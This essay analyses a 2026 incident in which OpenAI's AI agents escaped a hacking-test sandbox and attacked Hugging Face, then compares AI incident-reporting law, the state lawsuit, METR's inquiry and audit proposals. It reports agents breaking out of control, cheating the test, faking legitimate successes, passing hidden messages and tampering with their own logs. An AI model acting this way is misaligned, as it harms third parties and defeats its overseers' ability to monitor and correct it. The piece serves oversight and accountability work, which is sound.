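OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems and ran them in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction, and some of them got out. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents attacked it over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

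Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. It described the breach publicly on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the attacker had been its own AI. Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning data about its own customers.

Other cases came out over the following weeks. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI eventually told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had made 27 of those incidents public.

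### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

At a hearing in the state Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The text of the law, which AGORA reproduces, limits critical safety incidents to four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
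2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds. The fourth is harder to rule out because it doesn't require harm. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the developer.

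The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is harder to tell whether the agents showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents secretly cooperating to attack a real company might well show that, but an official could reply that agents cheating on a test are a long way from killing 50 people. The law provides no method for deciding, and the developer judges first because it has to file the report.

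A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, which is a fair description of the law as passed. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, but the same definition of an incident would have applied.

The state may have learned something from the summaries of in-house risks that large developers send the Office. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI told the Office or when. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

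New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but their definitions of a reportable event are close to California's, and a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event falls outside the definition. Europe's Code of Practice is broader. It gives companies five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the break-in would probably have been reportable, at least if one of the models involved was on the European market. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, because its power to do so began on 2 August.

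Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed both bills. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Legislators could fix much of this quickly, for example by requiring a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such an event is fairly easy to define because it has a date, a victim and computer logs. Escapes that harm no outsider are harder to define. If one developer has had more than 80 losses of control, officials would have to decide which ones developers must report, or they might receive more reports than they can read.

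### How the SEC's rule for cyberattacks compares

The SEC's rule for cyberattacks, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, took effect in December 2023. It gives a company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material, and the company has to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. If a company discovered a break-in on Monday 6 July and decided on Friday 17 July that it was material, it would have to file with the SEC by Thursday 23 July. California's 15 days run from the discovery, so a report there would be due on 21 July.

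The two deadlines are close together, but the triggers are very different. The SEC rule applies if a reasonable investor would think the attack important, so losing a lot of customers can be enough, even without an injury.

The SEC rule did not apply in July, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares. If OpenAI had been listed, the rule could have applied to it as the source of the attack. The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events "on or conducted through" a company's systems that put those systems or their data at risk, and OpenAI has said that the agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether investors would care. It might well have decided that they wouldn't, since it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and its products kept working, but it might have decided differently if it had expected a state to sue.

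Several companies, out of caution, have filed reports under Item 1.05 before concluding that an attack was material. Microsoft filed one in January 2024 after Russian state hackers read some of its executives' emails, and said the attack had not materially affected its operations. UnitedHealth's report, in February 2024, concerned an attack that disrupted payments across American health care and cost the company billions of dollars. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different part of the form for attacks they had not found to be material, so that investors would not mistake every report for a serious one. Fewer companies used Item 1.05 after that.

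In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a criminal gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack on it. In May 2025, five financial trade groups asked the SEC to repeal the rule, arguing that early publicity helps criminals and interferes with confidential reports to the authorities.

Form 8-K dates from 1936, but SEC staff did not publish guidance on cyberattacks until 2011, and a specific rule took another 12 years. California's legislators missed an important kind of incident in their first attempt, which is a fairly ordinary mistake for a new reporting law.

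### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The first of the state's two main accusations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI misled people about safety. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It says OpenAI did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about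 the attack, days later.

The state's second accusation is that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing some of the incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation.

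OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The testing group METR wrote one of those reports under an agreement that limited what it could examine. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

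The state did not sue under SB 53. The complaint cites two older and much more general laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- The law on public nuisance, which lets officials act against things that interfere with rights the whole community shares. Polluted rivers and blocked roads are traditional examples.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But the older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53 bans misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, and it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A claim under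 that law also avoids an argument about whether the break-in was a critical safety incident, which another part of the state government has already said it wasn't.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can be large because each defendant faces up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million under this law and a related advertising law because its marketing had hidden the risks of pelvic implants. The judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each, and an appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 people who read a false assurance from OpenAI, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. The state is also asking for restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the practices.

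The nuisance claim is the more unusual one because its main purpose is to remove a continuing danger. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. California has had mixed results with such claims. Three companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a nuisance case about lead paint in homes, but in 2021 an Orange County judge rejected one against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that its test is no longer a nuisance because it has since moved the test to a more isolated environment. If the state wins, the remedy would fit AI risk better than most securities law remedies, since a court could act before the next accident.

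Other officials are using similarly general laws. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. According to its Attorney General, Florida accuses the company of violating the state's law on unfair trade practices by falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims nationally, is stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. So far, consumer protection law has served much of the purpose for AI that antifraud liability serves for investors.

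### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had alleged nine months earlier, in February 2026, that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

It was the first model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the company's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released this one without them. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

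OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. But OpenAI has no definitive test for that, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

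Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No finding or penalty has become public since.

Outsiders would struggle to settle this dispute because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and then tested whether its model came within it. A listed company can choose how to read an ambiguous accounting rule, but its auditor and the SEC's staff can reject that reading, and the company can't change the rule by adding a note to its accounts. California's courts could similarly reject a developer's reading of its safety framework if the Attorney General brought a case. Good faith might not protect OpenAI there, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements and doesn't mention a developer's failure to follow its framework.

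The law could also make frameworks worse by giving developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise of specific safeguards at a specific threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan of the company's choice and honesty about whether the company follows it. If a standard-setter specified the minimum content of frameworks, vague promises would be much less useful as a defence.

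### What each enforcer can do

| Tool | Who can use it | What they have to show | Limit on the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General only | A missing report or document, a broken framework, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | Much the same | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
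| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | An intentional or negligent breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General and some local prosecutors; people who lost money can sue but can't collect penalties | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution |
| SEC action | SEC | A misleading statement or other breach; carelessness is enough for some charges | About $1.2m per violation or the gain from it, whichever is higher, plus repayment of profits |
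| Investor class action | People who bought the shares | Under Rule 10b-5, a knowing or reckless falsehood that caused a loss | The investors' losses |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would cost it just under eight minutes of revenue. New York's $3 million would cost it 23 minutes, and Europe's 3% of annual revenue would cost it 11 days. Even if California fined a developer of Anthropic's size the maximum for 80 separate violations, the total would be only about ten hours of revenue.

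The SEC's basic limit per violation is close to California's. SEC penalties can grow much larger because a court can instead set the penalty at whatever the company gained from the violation, and can also make the company hand over its profits. California's legislators could add a similar rule to SB 53, but it would be difficult to apply because skipping a safeguard usually lets a company release a model some weeks earlier, and nobody records what that time is worth.

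The SEC also uses its powers often. In the year to September 2024 it brought 583 enforcement actions and won orders for $8.2 billion, although more than half of that was against one bankrupt cryptocurrency company. The following year, its actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries fell 30%, to 56. Investors can sue without waiting for the SEC, which partly makes up for such declines. In 2024, investors settled 88 class actions for a total of $3.7 billion, with a median of $14 million.

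SB 53 has no such backup. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under it, so violations may go unpunished if the office has too few staff or the Attorney General is on good terms with the industry. Bonta has shown he is willing to sue, but a successor may not be. The AI Office depends less on one elected official, and it can demand information and access to models without going to court first. But it has had the power to fine for only four months.

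Executives also face personal penalties under securities law. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify its regular reports, and either can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. The SEC can also ask a court to ban someone from running any listed company. SB 53 penalises only the developer, so an executive who approves a misleading safety report faces no penalty under that law.

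Information usually has to come from inside the company first, and the two systems treat the people who provide it very differently. Someone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. In 2023 one person received nearly $279 million. California's AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and they can recover their legal costs if the company retaliates. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. But the law's special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it offers no reward. An award on the SEC's terms wouldn't help much, because a single SB 53 penalty can't exceed $1 million, just short of the SEC's minimum,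 and many staff at frontier developers own shares worth far more than any percentage of that penalty.

In July 2024, former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's employee agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. The SEC's rule against such agreements also applies to private companies.

These gaps seem to exist mostly because the AI rules are new. The SEC had no general power to seek fines until 1990, 56 years after Congress created it, and Congress set up the present whistleblower awards only in 2010. California's Attorney General could seek fines from the day the state's AI law took effect. Raising the maximum fine, paying whistleblowers and letting injured people sue would require legislation but no advances in the science of testing models.

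### Could investors' lawsuits police safety claims?

Anthropic now has public shareholders, as Google and Meta do, so a false statement about safety could lead to a securities suit. Suppose a developer writes in a safety report that its models have never left their sandbox, when its managers know of ten escapes. A fund then buys a million shares at $97. When the escapes become public, the price falls to $87 and the fund loses $10 million. If investors bought 200 million shares at the same price after the report and still held them, they would lose $2 billion, which is far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

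The SEC has already brought cases alleging false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were handling most of the orders. Three months later the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, of raising more than $42 million with claims about AI when contractors were completing the purchases by hand.

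In all of these cases, companies exaggerated what their AI could do. An investigator could check such a claim by, for example, counting how many orders a person had handled. Nobody accused these companies of making their AI sound safer than it was, which would usually be harder to prove.

Cases about other kinds of safety are a better guide. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, Boeing called the plane as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. In 2022 the company paid the SEC $200 million, a little over a day's revenue, for misleading investors. The SEC set the money aside for investors who had suffered losses, and the victims' families had to rely on other cases.

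A company can face a securities fraud claim over a statement that isn't in a financial report. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, after Russian hackers had used its product to get into government networks. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement on the company's website, which was written mainly for customers but which investors could also read. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. AI companies also publish safety frameworks and safety reports on their websites, so the same reasoning could apply to those documents.

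A warning that something might happen can also mislead investors if it already has. In 2018 Google found that a fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and didn't tell the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, continued to describe such problems to investors as things that might happen. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer would take a similar risk if it told investors its models "could" escape human control when it knew that some already had. Anthropic disclosed its four incidents in its prospectus, which protects it from this kind of claim over those incidents.

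But several features of securities law would leave many bad safety statements unpunished. One is that companies can often stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, only over a statement that the omission makes misleading. If OpenAI had been a listed company, publishing 27 incidents as examples and leaving out the rest might have been legal, but implying that there were only 27 might have been fraud.

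In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company hides facts about its basis. A developer's conclusion that a model's risk is low is largely an opinion. A 1995 law also protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it didn't apply to Anthropic's prospectus, but it can apply to the company's later statements.

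Investors must also have lost money to sue. If a developer lies about a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong, or the share price doesn't fall, investors have no claim. If the agents in July had reached a hospital's systems instead of Hugging Face's, the hospital would have had no claim under securities law, however much harm it suffered. The hospital and its patients would have had to sue for negligence or something similar. When investors win, the company or its insurers pay them, so part of the money comes from people who still own the shares.

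Heavier liability might also lead companies to publish less. SB 53 requires developers only to summarise their risk assessments and the results, so a cautious lawyer could cut a frank 200-page safety report to a few guarded pages without breaking the law. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring particular figures, such as incident counts, just as companies must include revenue in their accounts even if they fear a lawsuit.

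## METR's investigation at OpenAI: outside review without an audit profession

A penalty for a false safety statement works only if someone outside the company can find out that the statement is false. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers read some of its records and question its staff. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report is unusually detailed, but the inquiry fell far short of an audit.

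### What OpenAI agreed to

No law or official required the inquiry. METR had published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, so they spent six days there in total.

The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled ones in METR's proposal, such as which models took part, why agents joined the attack and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the other, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to pursue several topics:

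- whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how much the agents had compromised
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

METR had good reason to ask about a wider pattern because, according to The Decoder, it had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

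OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software store where the agents later communicated, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates leave out earlier and later activity. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. Most of what California alleges in its lawsuit, such as missed warning signs, fell outside the agreement too.

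OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. METR's investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the main model involved, an internal prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI wrote a separate report and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR didn't see that report before it came out.

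OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes.

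METR admitted that it didn't want to discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The terms of the investigation were still better than those in June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the investigators found

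OpenAI had said the attack happened because the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. The investigators concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found one another through the software store, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fake a legitimate success, and the attack on Hugging Face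 grew out of that work. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler tampering.

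To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, much as an accountant would check a sample of deliveries against invoices. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

METR's investigators couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves, because a single one often ran to millions of words or word fragments. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. It made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that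 this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but wasn't confident of noticing if it had. The investigators were relying on a model whose own conduct was under review, but they could not have covered so much material in six days without it.

### How the inquiry compares with an audit

| | Audit of a US-listed company | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Securities law requires one every year | None; OpenAI could have refused |
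| Written criteria | US GAAP or IFRS for the accounts, and PCAOB standards for the audit | Seven agreed questions |
| Licence | State-licensed accountants, at a firm registered with the PCAOB | No such licence exists |
| Access | Whatever the auditor needs; misleading an auditor is illegal | The data and staff that OpenAI provided |
| Opinion | Standard wording on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects | Findings and preliminary answers, with no verdict on OpenAI's safety |
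| Liability to readers | Investors can sue the auditor, most easily over a prospectus | None under the AI laws |
| Inspection of the auditor | The PCAOB, yearly for the largest firms | Nobody |
| Who pays | The company | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

An auditor who could examine only 18 days of a company's bank statements, chosen by the company, couldn't sign a clean opinion on the year's accounts. The SEC generally won't accept accounts without a clean opinion, so the company would have to give the auditor access to its records or risk losing its listing. If OpenAI had refused a request for data, METR could have complained or withdrawn, and OpenAI would have suffered only some embarrassment.

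METR is more financially independent of the companies it assesses than an accounting firm is of its clients, because it takes no fee from them. It relies on outside funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies control the access METR needs to do its work, so it has a reason to be tactful, much like an accounting firm that fears losing a client's fee.

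The investigators didn't call their work an audit, and accounting has a similar practice. When a company faces a scandal, its board often hires outside lawyers or accountants to look into agreed questions. The yearly audit goes on regardless, and both the audit and the outside investigation mattered in the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company.

### Enron, Wirecard and the auditors' inspectors

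Investors already had audits in 2001, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had strong reasons not to look closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. It also points out that, because of the consulting, Andersen was auditing work it had helped design. Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships it effectively controlled, and Andersen approved the accounts.

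The audit profession's own checks didn't catch the problems at Andersen, Enron's auditor. Big audit firms reviewed each other's work every three years, and in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced a clean review from Deloitte. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had practically ceased to exist. Ten days after the conviction, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted to misrecording $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

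The Act moved the hiring of auditors from the managers who prepare the accounts to a committee of independent directors. It also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge to hand over after five years. The Act created the PCAOB, which inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and smaller firms at least every three years. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, and a compulsory fee, paid mostly by listed companies, funds the organization.

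Auditors can still miss a simple lie, as EY did at Wirecard, which it audited for about a decade. In 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported suspicious accounting, Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the company's income because it hadn't received the documents it needed. Wirecard published the report and carried on. In June, EY refused to sign the annual accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks existed. Lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if Wirecard had no audited accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal. KPMG had warned of the problem, but Wirecard fell only when EY withheld a signature the company needed, and METR has no such signature to withhold.

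EY failed to make a basic check. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years it relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about the money. The German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on certain new audit clients for two years.

In 2022, inspectors at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 40% of the audits inspected. The rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. An auditor can do too little work and still reach the right answer, and the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures don't mean that 39% of accounts were wrong. Inspection seems to help. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared foreign auditors in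 countries that let the PCAOB in with those in countries that kept it out, and found that the auditors open to inspection reported more problems at their clients.

The board is the institution that Brundage and colleagues most want to copy for AI, but it is only 24 years old and came close to being abolished in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to give its work to the SEC. The Senate's budget rules kept this out of the final law. The SEC's leadership pushed out the board's chair that summer. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members, and cut the board's budget by about 9%.

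### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access and compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside big banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

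The first result came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster.

With this access, METR still found something that no outsider could have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Comparing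 a public claim with the private record behind it is the core of an auditor's job. Small differences near a threshold matter in accounting too, and SEC staff have warned since 1999 that a minor misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own agreed scope:

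- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
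- METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, are the other two.

The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who don't know what an assessor couldn't see may take its silence as reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

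Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. The last point is hard to answer because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who can order it to change what it does, while Anthropic's arrangement is a promise that a later management could end. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight. A law requiring that access could fix much of this without new science.

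### Illinois's audits

Illinois will be the first state to require something like this by law, when its yearly audits of large frontier developers start in 2028. The legal mandate brings AI fairly close to securities law in that respect, but most of the other gaps remain, since no American state licenses AI safety auditors and no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects them. An accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a nonprofit such as METR could plausibly bid for the work.

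The criteria will probably be thin too. Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that is both detailed and widely accepted. They also note that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but set few standards for its quality. Auditors will therefore presumably judge each developer mainly against the law's procedures and the developer's own framework. They could confirm that a company ran the promised tests before release and reported the results accurately, but they would have no agreed basis for calling its biological-weapons threshold too high.

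Even that limited kind of audit could settle some disputes. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, the argument was about what an ambiguous sentence meant. An auditor could have read the internal messages from when OpenAI wrote the sentence to check whether staff had understood it the same way before the company wanted to release the model.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires outside evaluation, but only to the extent that a company can find qualified assessors, as Brundage and colleagues note. That is a large exception while there are so few of them.

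### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. In January 2026, he and 47 others published a proposal to audit whole companies, because one model can look safe while the company uses a riskier one internally. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January, and the costs are very rough.

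| Level | Length and access | What it could miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with a little internal information | Anything the company conceals; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, test logs and interviews across several teams | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
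| 3, high | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, soon, the second for the leading companies. They think the fourth might eventually be needed, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

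METR's August inquiry doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In six days on site, METR saw far more of the agents' raw reasoning than a level 1 audit would need, but it examined only one episode and had to exclude OpenAI's safeguards. The embedded assessors come closer to level 2 because they spend weeks or months working inside the company. Level 3 requires authority to examine any system or decision, which OpenAI's assessors lack because they work within agreed scopes.

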